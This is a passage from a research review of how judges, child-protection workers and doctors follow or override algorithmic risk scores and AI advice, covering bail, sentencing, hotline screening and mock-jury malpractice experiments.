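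Yet seeing the score raised judges' agreement with the tool by about the same amount in both courts, from 42% to 48% in Utah and from 70% to 75.5% in Dane County. Most of the difference in override rates existed before the judges saw a score. It came from how strict the judges and the local rule were, so it is weak evidence of how the judges felt about algorithms.

### How little there was to gain

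The comparisons by Ben-Michael and colleagues cover about 40% of the trial's cases. Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024) report the results for the full 30 months, with two years of follow-up, in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*. The commissioners' decisions again moved modestly towards the recommendations. Among defendants who scored 5 for the risk of a new arrest, for example, 45% got signature bonds when the commissioner saw the score, compared with 58% when the commissioner did not.

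These changes had no detectable effect on outcomes. New arrests followed in 28% of cases with the score and 27% of cases without it. Missed court dates, violent crime, days in jail and measures of racial fairness also did not differ significantly. The interim analysis had therefore not missed a benefit that showed up with more data, though the comparison with the tool acting alone is still based on the interim cases.

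Griffin and colleagues offer two explanations, which they call their best guesses. The first is that the scores didn't separate risky defendants from safe ones very well in Dane County. Among people who spent at least one day out of jail before their case ended, those scored as high risk for missing court missed it only modestly more often than those scored as low risk. The scores may have been somewhat better than this suggests, because commissioners could order closer supervision for people who seemed risky, and supervision may have kept some of them from missing court.

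The other explanation is that cash bail made little difference. The researchers estimate that only about 5% of defendants would misbehave on a signature bond but not on cash bail. If so, even a perfect forecast of who would be arrested again could prevent few arrests. Ben-Michael and colleagues' method counts cash bail as correct for anyone who would have been arrested on a signature bond, including people whom cash bail wouldn't have stopped. Imai, Shin and colleagues object to risk scores in general because a score that predicts only what people do when released can't identify the people whose behavior cash bail would change.

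The commissioners rejected nearly half of the recommendations for cash bail. If the county had treated this as algorithm aversion and made them follow every recommendation, 162 of the 948 defendants in the second table would have received cash bail instead of signature bonds, and 70 would have received signature bonds instead of cash bail. That is a net increase of 92 people with cash bail, and the trial gives no good reason to expect that it would have reduced crime. The commissioners gave the score little weight, but there is no sign that it was accurate enough to deserve more, so their frequent overrides did not necessarily make decisions worse.

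The score may still have made decisions more consistent. In *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System*, Greiner, Halen and colleagues (2020) found in the interim data that the type and amount of bail varied less when commissioners had the printout. Some people would value consistency even if it prevented no crime, although less variation overall doesn't prove that similar defendants got more similar treatment. In *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, Clark-Bernhardt (2019) announced that the county would print the score for every eligible defendant in custody from January 2020, four years before the final report found no effect on outcomes.

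## Reforms that depended on judges following the score

Some places have adopted risk scores to send fewer people to jail. These reforms work only to the extent that judges accept the recommendations for leniency.

### Virginia's box on the cover sheet

In 1994, Virginia abolished parole and lengthened sentences for violent offenders. To free prison beds for them, the state set a goal of keeping 25% of nonviolent offenders out of jail and prison. Its sentencing commission built a risk score to identify candidates for this, and courts across the state began using it in July 2002. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) used the state's sentencing records to examine what judges did with the score.

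The tool covers people convicted of drug offences, theft or fraud who have no record of violence and for whom the state's voluntary guidelines recommend jail or prison. It adds up points for facts such as age, sex, employment, marital status and criminal record to predict whether someone will be convicted of a new felony within three years. The commission chose a cut-off meant to pick out the quarter of offenders with the lowest scores. For anyone below it, an official ticks a box labelled "Recommended for Alternative Punishment" on the judge's cover sheet. The recommended alternative to jail is probation or a similar sentence, and the alternative to prison is probation or a shorter term in jail.

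These recommendations affected sentencing even though judges followed only 44% of them. Offenders who scored just low enough to get one were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than those who narrowly missed it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter.

Yet judges did not lock up fewer people overall. Stevenson and Doleac compared the change after July 2002 with the change among felony offenders whom the tool did not cover, and found no net effect on incarceration or sentence length. Judges seem to have treated an empty box as a reason to be harsher. Suppose a judge used to divert 24 of every 100 offenders regardless of score, including six of the 25 below the cut-off and 18 of the 75 above it. If she now diverts 11 of the 25 and 13 of the 75, she still jails 76 people, but more of them have scores above the cut-off. The real rates were similar, as Virginia's judges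 diverted 44% of the offenders with a tick and 16% of those without.

Reoffending did not clearly fall, even though jailing riskier people in place of safer ones should have reduced it. The main estimate was a rise of about one percentage point in new felony convictions within three years. Stevenson and Doleac found no sign that imprisonment had made the high scorers more likely to offend. Offenders just above the cut-off were more likely to be incarcerated than those just below it, and 8 percentage points less likely to face a new felony charge within three years.

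The score's weakness is a better explanation. In their *Online Appendix* (2023), Stevenson and Doleac report an AUC of 0.579 for the score, where 0.5 is no better than chance. A machine-learning model that used many more facts reached only 0.591. Low-level nonviolent offenders are hard to rank because they resemble one another. A score this weak deserves little weight, so judges could reject more than half of its recommendations without being averse to algorithms.

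Judges also shared the decision with prosecutors. Most felony convictions come from guilty pleas, often with a sentence the two sides have already negotiated. About 30% of offenders who appeared eligible had no score on file. Some were probably ineligible for reasons missing from the data, but commission staff said officials were less likely to fill in the form when a plea deal had fixed the sentence.

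### Leniency for young offenders

Being under 30 adds 13 points to the Virginia score, more than the 9 points for five or more previous incarcerations. Judges partly resisted this penalty for youth. Among offenders with the same score and guideline sentence, they diverted those under 23 6 to 7 percentage points more often than older offenders, whether or not the tool had recommended diversion.

After the tool arrived, young offenders' chance of incarceration still rose by 4 percentage points relative to older offenders. Stevenson and Doleac estimate that it would have risen by 15 points if judges had followed every recommendation.

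This leniency looks deliberate. Slobogin and Stevenson (2018), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments and the Double-Edged Sword of Youth*, point out that youth makes a person more likely to reoffend but also less to blame. A judge can weigh the two only if she knows how much age raised the score. In Virginia she could look up the score in the worksheets, but the cover sheet showed only the box.

The racial pattern has no such justification. Black defendants received sentences about 12% longer than other defendants with the same score, guideline sentence and judge. The racial gap in sentences did not detectably widen statewide after the tool arrived, but in the courts where judges responded to it most, black defendants' sentences grew by about 17% relative to white defendants'. Black defendants tended to have higher scores, and judges made exceptions more often for high-scoring white defendants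 than for high-scoring black defendants. The researchers call the increase in those courts a red flag but hesitate to generalize from it, because judges who respond more to the tool may differ in other ways.

Stevenson and Doleac also tested whether judges were using better information about risk when they departed from the tool's advice. They built a second risk score from fuller records and found no evidence that it predicted which offenders judges would treat differently. That test can't detect information that never reached the records, such as a job offer or a family willing to take the offender in.

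### What full compliance would have done

Judges' interest in the tool faded. They diverted 45–50% of low scorers in the early years and 35–40% later. The extra leniency just below the cut-off was largest in the first two years, and in most later periods it was too small to distinguish from zero. The effects of novelty and training may have worn off, or judges may have decided that the score was not very informative. In a survey of Virginia judges, one compared using the score to going to psychics, and only half said that they always or almost always considered it.

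In the published version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) conclude from simulations that if judges had strictly followed the score, incarceration would have fallen but young people's sentences would have grown longer. If diversion meant that every low scorer avoided jail and prison, the incarceration rate would have fallen by about 19 percentage points. If it meant a year in jail for those facing prison, the rate would have fallen by about seven points.

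The simulation also implies slightly more reoffending, according to the review *Man and machine*. That estimate assumes the people judges locked up would have reoffended as often as released people with the same scores. If judges had good reasons for choosing whom to lock up, the true increase would be larger. So judges' overrides prevented the reform from reducing incarceration, but following the tool would also have had drawbacks, and many people would object to the extra punishment of the young.

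### Kentucky's new recommendation for an old score

Kentucky tried a similar reform at the bail stage. The state has scored defendants before trial since 1976, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, where Albright works. In early 2011, a court officer could tell the judge by phone whether a defendant had a low, moderate or high risk of missing court or being arrested again. A law that took effect that June recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk. The law's recommendation covered 90% of cases, but judges had been granting release without money bail in only 32%. The scoring method did not change, so Albright could measure the effect of adding a recommendation to a score that judges already had.

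Lenient bail became about 15 percentage points more common among low- and moderate-risk defendants, up from 31%, with no similar rise among high-risk defendants. But the law also required judges to consider the risk level, which some had previously ignored, so the score itself could account for part of the change. Albright estimated that judges had already been using the score in about 80% of cases. The 30–40% increase in borderline cases mentioned earlier allows for this. Lenient bail was rare in those cases, so even a 40% increase means that only about six more defendants in every 100 received it.

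Lenient bail also rose by about 15 points for defendants on minor charges with no risk factors, even though a judge doesn't need a score to see that they are low-risk.

Albright explains these results with a model of a judge who worries about her reputation. She requires money bail when

p × M > d × D.

Here p is the chance that the defendant will miss court or be arrested again if the judge releases him without bail, and M is the blame she would then face. The chance that money bail would keep him in jail is d, and D is the blame for jailing him. A lenient recommendation lowers M, because she can say she followed the state's advice. Suppose d is 0.5, D is 4 and M is 10. She requires bail when p is above 20%. If the recommendation halves M, she requires it only when p is above 40%, although her forecast of his behavior has not changed.

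The data fit this account but don't prove it. Judges may have changed their decisions because the legislature had made its wishes clear, whether or not they feared blame. In the paper's current abstract, Albright says more broadly that recommendations change "the cost of certain decisions".

The effect was limited, whatever its cause. Even after the rise from 31% to about 46%, judges still required money bail from more than half of the defendants for whom the state recommended leniency. A judge could override the recommendation just by giving the officer a reason, such as "flight risk". The early gains may not have lasted. The Intercept (2020) reports a 13-point rise in release without bail in the months after Kentucky made the assessments mandatory. But *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (Esthappan, 2024) cites an evaluation by Stevenson which found that, as official support for the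 tool declined, judges' use of it later fell as sharply as it had risen.

Kentucky also ran a programme that automatically released people arrested for low-level offences without bail, so the reform did not depend on judges' cooperation. *No Money Bail, No Problems?* (Albright, 2025) estimates that the programme cut the total hours people spent in detention by 43%. Missed court dates rose by 3.3 percentage points, and rearrests rose by 0.7 points, though the rise in rearrests could be due to chance. These defendants faced less serious charges than many who go before judges, so the same approach might have worse results with other defendants.

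### Scores as political cover

Virginia's separate tool for sex offenders gives some support to Albright's account. It could only raise the upper end of the recommended sentence, and only for offenders with high scores. Yet after courts adopted it, people convicted of rape were 5 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 24% shorter. Stevenson and Doleac think, and several judges told them, that a low score made judges feel safer being lenient because they could point to a second opinion if the offender committed another crime.

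Esthappan heard similar reasoning from 27 judges who handled pretrial hearings in four large urban courts. One said he sometimes cited the score to justify releasing a defendant whom the victim wanted locked up. Judges in another court had a "rule", named after the local newspaper, of avoiding any decision that might appear in it the next day. Most of the hearings Esthappan observed opened with a statement that a validated risk assessment guided the judge's decisions. When a score was inconvenient, judges would rule against it and say they were doing so "despite" the score.

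This protection is uneven. A judge who releases a high-scoring defendant can expect criticism if the defendant commits a crime, but a judge who jails a low-scoring one faces no political consequences, because nobody learns that the defendant would have behaved well. Judges therefore have more to fear from lenient overrides than from harsh ones, but a reform meant to reduce jailing depends on them avoiding the harsh ones.

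*Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* reports that judges up for re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and pretrial misconduct hardly changed. The tool presumably did not become more accurate before the vote, so the judges seem to have been responding to public scrutiny.

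Some of the judges Esthappan interviewed had simpler reasons for using or ignoring a score. One said that when he had no time to read the file, he went straight to the score. Another paid attention only to very high or very low scores. A third judge had rejected a high score for a 62-year-old charged with possessing a tenth of a gram of crack, because the score reflected a long criminal record. Esthappan later watched her detain a man with a low score who was accused of using a high-capacity ammunition magazine. The interviews show which reasons judges are willing to give, but not how often each reason changes a decision or how those decisions turn out.

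### Judges who follow more recommendations

In *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment*, a study for the research organization RAND, Anwar, Engberg and colleagues (2024) found that judges with fewer overrides jailed fewer people, as we would expect if overrides weaken these reforms. When the tool recommended release, 15% of judges followed it less than 40% of the time, while 22% followed it more than 70% of the time. The judges who followed it most released over three times as many defendants as those who followed it least. Defendants assigned to the two groups of judges had the same rate of reoffending, and racial gaps in detention were smaller among judges who followed the tool more.

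All the judges compared received recommendations and decided for themselves how often to follow them. The comparison shows what greater compliance would do only if the judges who complied more and those who complied less handled similar defendants. Their defendants may have differed, because the area a judge represents helps to predict how often the judge follows the tool. If the defendants were similar, the result is good evidence that the stricter judges were jailing many people with no benefit to public safety.

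It still would not show that the tool had made the other judges more lenient. A judge who releases nearly everyone will agree with nearly every recommendation to release, even if she never reads them.

*Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment* (Goh, Rempel and Weill, 2025) examined 251,917 decisions from 2021 to 2023. For nonviolent felonies, judges in the Bronx followed 72% of recommendations for release without conditions, compared with 39–43% in Manhattan, Queens and Staten Island. But Bronx judges were also the most likely to release people against the tool's advice. They appear to have been more lenient than their colleagues, so their high rate of agreement is little evidence of how much they trusted the tool.

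### Releases that New York's judges refused

New York's tool predicts only whether someone will attend every court date. It recommended release without conditions for 88% of defendants. Judges followed that recommendation in 83% of misdemeanour cases, 51% of nonviolent felony cases and 30% of violent felony cases. In the violent felony cases, they set bail or ordered detention 41% of the time and released most of the remaining defendants under supervision.

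The tool recommended release at nearly the same rate for black, Hispanic and white defendants, but judges did not follow its recommendations equally for the three groups. The table shows what judges did in violent felony cases where the tool recommended release without conditions.

| Defendant | Released without conditions | Bail or detention |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 26% | 44% |
| Hispanic | 32% | 39% |
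| White | 43% | 29% |

Differences in criminal history, housing and other recorded facts explain part of the gap. After adjusting for them, Goh, Rempel and Weill found that black defendants were still 9 percentage points less likely than white defendants to be released without conditions. Even the explained part is hard to defend, because the tool had already counted criminal history and housing. A judge who sets bail because a defendant is homeless, despite a recommendation for release, counts the defendant's homelessness a second time.

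Of the people released after a favourable recommendation, 90% attended every court date. If the same were true of those who had to post bail, requiring it would do net harm unless a missed date is more than nine times as bad as needless bail. The selective labels problem makes that threshold uncertain, since judges may have required bail from the people least likely to return. The study also doesn't show whether judges ignored the recommendation or read it and disagreed.

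### Mistaken forecasts and different aims

A judge who overrides a score may be wrong about what the defendant will do, or may have a different view of what the decision is for. The law helps to distinguish the two. Virginia's judges could treat youth as a reason for leniency because a sentence is partly about blame. In New York, bail is meant to ensure that defendants return to court, and judges may not set it because someone seems dangerous. Goh, Rempel and Weill report that a violent felony charge does not make a defendant less likely to return. A New York judge who requires bail because of such a charge is therefore either forecasting poorly or pursuing public safety, which the law rules out. Her decision is still somewhat defensible, because the same statute requires her to consider whether the alleged offence caused serious harm and whether the defendant has a history of using guns.

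Judges can also accept a score but reject the rule that turns it into a recommendation. Kentucky's scores ran from 0 to 24, and the state recommended lenient bail for anyone below 14. Albright calculates that a cut-off of 4 would have matched how lenient judges already were. The legislature chose to accept more risk to jail fewer people. A judge who thought that too dangerous could override most of the recommendations without doubting any of the scores, so teaching her how accurate the tool is would not change her mind.

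Stevenson and Doleac argue that economists have overlooked such differences and so exaggerated how badly judges predict. If judges also try to avoid jailing young people before trial, simulations like that of Kleinberg and colleagues count deliberate leniency as error. The objection is reasonable, but such leniency can't fully explain why judges did worse than the tool in the large city described earlier, because most still did worse when Angelova and colleagues compared defendants of similar ages.

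### Little sign of over-reliance

In *Man and machine*, Arthur Dyevre and Ahmad Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have so far had modest effects, at most, on bail and sentencing. The most favourable figures they cite come from a review of 22 observational studies, which linked the tools to 37% lower odds of incarceration and 15% lower odds of reoffending. More than half of those studies had a serious risk of bias, and the Dane County trial found no clear improvement in outcomes.

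Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also find no evidence that judges use the scores as a substitute for thinking. Judges in Virginia relied on the tool less over time, whereas growing automation bias would have led them to rely on it more. This weakens the case for the safeguards in *Loomis* and the EU's AI Act, which address only over-reliance.

The evidence is thin, though, and covers only a few tools, nearly all in American courts. Frequent overrides don't rule out over-reliance, because a judge can reject most recommendations and still accept a wrong one when she is rushed. Researchers have mostly studied the advice judges rejected. When a judge accepts bad advice to detain someone, the mistake is hidden because no one can observe what that person would have done if released (the selective labels problem).

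## Child-protection calls in Allegheny County: workers and wrong scores

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, gives its child-protection staff a risk score for most of the families that callers report. For about the first year and a half, a software fault made some of those scores wrong. The fault gave researchers cases in which they knew the advice was wrong, which they need to find out whether people accept wrong advice.

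### From a phone call to a score

The county's hotline receives 15,000 calls a year, according to *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021). State law requires an investigation when the caller alleges abuse, such as physical injury or sexual abuse. Most calls concern neglect or other risks, and for these the county can either send an investigator or close the report. An investigation can distress a family that has done nothing wrong, but a child can die if the county misses a danger.

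Since August 2016, workers have made this choice with the help of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) describes it as the first automated model of its kind in child protection. A worker takes the call, looks up the family in the county's records and assesses the danger. She then runs the tool, which produces a score from 1 to 20, and passes her report to a supervisor, who makes the final decision. The score is based on the county's records on the children and adults in the report, such as earlier reports and time in jail, and not on what the caller said.

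The first version of the tool combined two models. One estimated the chance that a child would enter foster care within two years if the county investigated, and the other estimated the chance that someone would report the child again within two years if it did not. Workers saw the highest score that either model gave to any child in the report. If a child scored 18 or more for foster care, the tool labelled the investigation "mandatory", and workers needed a supervisor's approval to close the report.

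### When the score was wrong

De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied what workers did while a software fault made some scores wrong. The software that fetched the county's records sometimes returned a zero instead of the true value, so the tool could score a mother with several earlier reports as if she had none. Most scores were still right or nearly right, but some foster-care scores were more than 12 points too low, and other scores were too high.

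The researchers later recalculated the score that each worker should have seen. Their data cover 11,802 calls in which a worker saw a score and was free to decide whether to investigate. Suppose two calls both show a score of 13, but the correct score is 13 for one and 18 for the other. Workers who relied only on the displayed score would investigate both kinds of call equally often, but the actual rates were very different.

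| Calls after the tool's introduction | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| Score shown 11–15, correct score higher | almost 60% |
| Score shown 11–15, correct score the same or lower | around 30% |
| Labelled mandatory | 66% |
| Labelled mandatory by mistake | 57% |
| Should have had the mandatory label, whether or not it appeared | 71% |

Workers were evidently using information that pointed towards the correct score. They compensated better for scores that were too low than for scores that were too high. Their compensation for high scores made a clear difference only at the top of the scale, and even there they investigated more than half of the calls mistakenly labelled mandatory. That may have been reasonable, since the correct scores for many of those families were probably still fairly high.

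The extra investigations seem to have been worthwhile. Investigators, who don't see the score, visit each family and decide whether it needs continuing services. Among investigated families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, more than half of those whose score was too low received services, compared with 15% of the others. Investigators may have been responding to the same family history as the hotline workers, so their decisions are not a fully independent check.

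### Catching errors or ignoring the tool

These results don't show that workers noticed when a score was wrong. If workers had ignored the tool and judged each family from the call and the records, their decisions would also have matched the correct score more closely than the displayed one.

De-Arteaga and colleagues argue that workers did not ignore the tool, because their decisions changed when it was introduced. Workers investigated about 45% of calls both before and after, but afterward they chose more families with high correct scores and fewer with low ones. Among calls that should have had the mandatory label, the share they investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

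It is hard to attribute that rise to the displayed scores, because workers investigated about the same share of these calls whatever score they saw, even when it was more than 12 points too low. The rise may instead have happened because running the tool prompted workers to read the records more carefully. But there may also have been too few badly wrong scores to detect a moderate effect.

The recalculated scores are also imperfect, because some of the records they used had changed since the call. For example, the county may have later identified a different adult as the alleged perpetrator. If investigations led to such updates, the updates could have raised the recalculated scores of the families that workers chose to investigate. Workers would then seem to have caught errors that did not exist at the time of the call. De-Arteaga and colleagues think these updates affected the scores less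 than the false zeros did.

Despite these doubts, the workers clearly did not follow the displayed scores blindly, unlike the physicians who kept basing treatment on worthless AI labels.

### Racial gaps with and without the workers

Allegheny's workers seem to have reduced racial disparities when they departed from their tool, whereas judges in Virginia and New York departed from theirs in ways that favoured white defendants. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compared the workers' decisions with a hypothetical rule that investigates every child with a score of 15 or more and nobody else. The county then sent the researchers corrected data, and *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) repeated the analysis. The table gives the corrected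 figures.

| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| The score alone | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

The choice of cut-off exaggerates the difference between the rule and the workers. In the corrected data, the rule would have investigated about 59% of these children, while the workers investigated about 47%. A fairer comparison would hold that share equal, as Angelova and colleagues did for bail. A stricter rule that investigated only the mandatory cases would have covered fewer children than the workers did, with a gap of 11.7 points. The workers' share lies between those of the two rules, and their gap is smaller than either rule's, so the finding would probably hold in a fairer comparison, but with a smaller difference.

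Interviews and observation of 13 staff suggest that workers narrowed the racial gap by considering the whole report and discounting history that seemed irrelevant. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a post by one of the researchers, quotes a worker saying that a prison term ten years ago "has nothing to do with what's going on today".

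A smaller gap is not necessarily better, because investigating equal shares of both groups could leave some Black children unprotected if more of the Black children in these reports were in danger. The researchers tried to measure accuracy, counting a decision to investigate as correct if the child entered foster care within two years or someone reported the child again within two months. In the first analysis, the score alone was right for 51.0% of children and the workers for 46.5%. With the corrected data, the workers were right slightly more often, at 50.4% against 48.4%. Stapleton and colleagues no longer claim that either was more accurate.

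Rittenhouse and colleagues, two of whom helped develop the tool, call the comparison with the score alone "purely theoretical" because the county never intended the tool to decide by itself. They instead compare calls from before and after the county introduced the tool, using data from 2010 to 2019. The racial gap in investigations, initially 11 percentage points, fell by about 3 points. The gap in removals from home within three months fell by 1.7 points, or 48%. Both changes were concentrated among high-scoring families, where the mandatory label applied.

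Their estimate for investigations is larger than the table's change of less than one point. It covers a longer period, counts calls instead of children, and adjusts for differences such as the type of allegation. It also assumes that the gap would have stayed the same without the tool.

Both sides can be right. Workers may have treated the two groups more evenly than they would have by following the score alone, and the score may have made workers a little more consistent. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) is more critical, arguing that the tool complicated decisions and left workers to offset its bias.

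### A randomized trial in Colorado

Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, tested whether a similar tool made children safer in a large Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022. Teams of about five workers met each weekday to discuss new reports. They saw scores for a randomly chosen group of families but not for the rest. The trial included 4,681 children.

The Colorado tool also predicted removal from home without using the current allegation. It had no mandatory label and made no recommendation. Workers didn't have to consult it, but they wrote down the score in at least 73% of the cases where it was available.

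Children in the group with scores had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injury, or about 0.13 per child instead of 0.17. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.068). An index that also includes other hospital visits associated with maltreatment was 0.05 standard deviations lower in this group (p = 0.046). For comparison, children who entered foster care during the trial scored 0.46 standard deviations higher on the index than those who did not. The tool had no detectable effect on removals or new reports, though the trial was too small to rule out substantial changes in removals.

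The teams did not achieve this by investigating more families or by following the score. They investigated about 30% of reports overall, and seeing the scores did not make them more likely to investigate high-scoring children.

They chose different children, however. Among the children whom teams decided not to investigate, those in the group with scores later had 0.06 standard deviations less harm on the hospital index. The two groups were alike at the start, and these children were not investigated after that first report, so the difference suggests the scores helped teams recognize which children were safe. Investigators also found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited in the group with scores, compared with 6% in the other group.

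The clearest sign of better overrides comes from children with the highest score, 20, whom teams chose not to investigate. These children's later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when teams had not seen the score, compared with 0.1 when they had. The estimate of this improvement is imprecise (p = 0.070), but it suggests that requiring teams to investigate every child with a 20 would have brought little benefit.

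In notes from the meetings, teams with scores were more likely to mention siblings and custody, and to use words such as "new" and "prior". Grimon and Mills think the score helped by sparing workers the effort of piecing together a family's history, so they could concentrate on what had changed. The benefits came almost entirely in complicated cases, such as those where the notes showed uncertainty. The researchers can't rule out that seeing any number at all reminded teams to consider the family's past.

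Grimon and Mills conclude that workers using the tool would outperform the tool alone. This is less certain because no group in the trial left decisions to the tool, so they had to estimate its results. Under assumptions that favour the tool, workers who saw the scores did slightly better than the tool alone, but the difference could be due to chance.

The evidence on inequality is also weaker than it once appeared. Gaps in harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income seemed to shrink by half or more, but this could be due to chance. *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, from the county's human services department (Allegheny County DHS, 2024), lists the narrowing as statistically significant, citing an earlier version of the study. Grimon and Mills have since found an error in the test they used in earlier versions.

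### What helped workers override well

Workers in both counties had information about the present danger that the tool lacked. Grimon and Mills give two examples from the Colorado training, both exceptions as clear as Meehl's broken leg. If the caller clearly alleges sexual abuse, the report must be investigated, however low the score and even if the child has no history. A report should not be investigated if the caller describes something that the law doesn't count as abuse or neglect, even if the family has a long history.

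Allegheny's workers could also check the records behind the score, which still showed the facts that the software had turned into zeros. De-Arteaga and colleagues add that these workers had learned to screen calls before the tool existed. People hired later might be less able to screen calls without it. Rittenhouse and colleagues point out that the workers did not hear what happened to the families afterwards. Even the experienced workers therefore had little chance to learn from their mistakes.

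Supervisors had to document their reasons for closing a mandatory case, which made overriding harder, yet about a third of mandatory calls still went uninvestigated. The need for approval may have discouraged good overrides as well as careless ones. De-Arteaga and colleagues could not test the effects of supervision, experience or access to records separately, because all the workers had the same arrangements.

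The tool also gave no explanation for its scores. A list of the facts behind each score might have exposed the false zeros, but it might equally have led workers to think they didn't need to open the records.

Workers' disagreements with the tool do not seem to have come from a dislike of algorithms. Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers disregarded middling scores and paid attention to very high or very low ones, but seldom changed a decision to fit the score. When they disagreed with a score, they said that the tool emphasised the past and missed context, but they did not object to using it on principle. These explanations are plausible because workers do have information the tool lacks, but a worker could give the same explanations for a bad override.

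### Children whom nobody visited

The selective labels problem is severe in child protection. If an Allegheny worker wrongly closes a report, the county may learn of the mistake only if someone calls again. De-Arteaga and colleagues' evidence on services covers only the families that workers investigated, so it can't show how many children were in danger when workers saw a score that was too low and didn't investigate.

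Foster-care records don't reliably show whether the county was right to close a report. A child is less likely to enter foster care if nobody investigates, so closing the report can look correct partly because the county did nothing. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that this distorts their estimate of the score's accuracy, since they had to judge hypothetical investigations by what happened when nobody investigated.

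The hospital records in the Colorado trial are better evidence because they cover children whether or not anyone investigated. They still leave out neglect that never brings a child to hospital, and they can't show whether an investigator's visit would have protected any particular child.

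## Juries and patients: the price of departing from an AI

Child-protection workers seldom learn what happened to the families they decided not to visit, but a doctor may learn of a mistake from a lawsuit. If an AI flagged the problem she missed, the patient's lawyer can tell the jury that she was warned.

### How a jury judges a missed finding

A patient who sues for malpractice must prove that the doctor owed a duty of care, breached it, and thereby caused an injury. In the United States, a lay jury usually decides whether there was a breach after hearing experts hired by each side. German courts appoint an independent expert, whose opinion often settles the matter, as Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*. The test in both countries is roughly whether a reasonably careful doctor could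 have acted the same way, so a mistake alone is not negligence.

*Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin, who observed that even lay jurors can see an abnormality on an image once someone points it out, and they then find it hard to excuse a trained specialist for missing it. The defence can reply that the abnormality is obvious only in hindsight. An AI's flag weakens that reply because the software marked the spot before anyone knew what would happen to the patient.

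The AI's flag is fair evidence that the abnormality was detectable, and a careful radiologist would look again after seeing it. But patients sue over the overrides that went wrong, so the jury doesn't hear about the false flags that the same radiologist dismissed that week.

### Mock jurors and a flag the radiologist rejected

In an experiment published in *NEJM AI* in 2025, Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues measured how much such a flag matters. They recruited 652 members of the public for a case about a missed brain bleed and 682 for one about a missed lung cancer. Each read one version of a case and said whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. A "no" counted as siding with the patient. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the results for all five versions.

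| What participants read about the AI | Sided with the patient, brain bleed | Sided with the patient, lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI involved | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed the finding | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it; 1% of its all-clears are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI flagged the finding | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI flagged it; 50% of its flags are wrong | 48.8% | 73.1% |

When the radiologist rejected a correct flag from the AI, participants' support for the radiologist was about 17 percentage points lower in the first case and 13 points lower in the second than when the radiologist used no AI. If the AI had also missed the finding, that made no clear difference to support unless participants learned the AI's error rate.

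Telling participants that half of the AI's flags were false removed the whole penalty in the brain-bleed case, but less than half of it in the lung cancer case. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), Bernstein suggests that people tend to assume AI is perfect and sympathize more with radiologists once they learn otherwise. Some hospital tools produce an even higher share of false flags, such as the sepsis tool described earlier, whose flags were false about 85% of the time. Nobody has shown whether hearing a figure that high would make jurors even more forgiving.

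The other error rate, the share of the AI's all-clears that are wrong, is easier to misread. If one scan in 100 shows a bleed, software that never flagged anything would also be wrong in only 1% of its all-clears. A juror might wrongly take the 1% to mean that the AI catches 99% of bleeds, and excuse the radiologist on the grounds that this bleed must have been nearly invisible.

A follow-up in *Nature Health* in March 2026 changed the radiologist's routine instead of the information about the AI. According to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, 282 participants read about the missed brain bleed. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after the AI had flagged it. In the other, she read it before seeing the AI's result and again afterwards. Nearly 75% found a breach of duty when she read the scan once, compared with 53%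 when she read it twice, although she missed the bleed in both versions.

The 53% is close to the 56% who found a breach in the earlier experiment without AI, so a second reading may remove most of the penalty. A second reading takes time that busy radiologists may not have, though, and nobody knows whether it protects a radiologist when the AI also misses the abnormality, according to the managed-care journal AJMC (2026).

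### Accepting or rejecting advice on treatment

Legal scholars had warned that malpractice law would discourage doctors from following an AI's unusual advice, because the law favours standard care. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) tested this with an earlier experiment on treatment decisions. They ran it in March 2020 with a sample of US adults, 1,356 of whom passed the comprehension checks.

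Participants read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose doctor consulted an AI on the dose of a chemotherapy drug. The AI advised either the standard dose or one five times as large, and the doctor accepted or rejected the advice. The patient was harmed in every version. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision, and higher ratings meant less blame.

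Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023–24 with 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors, who stood in for court-appointed experts. The table groups the average ratings from both studies by the dose the patient received.

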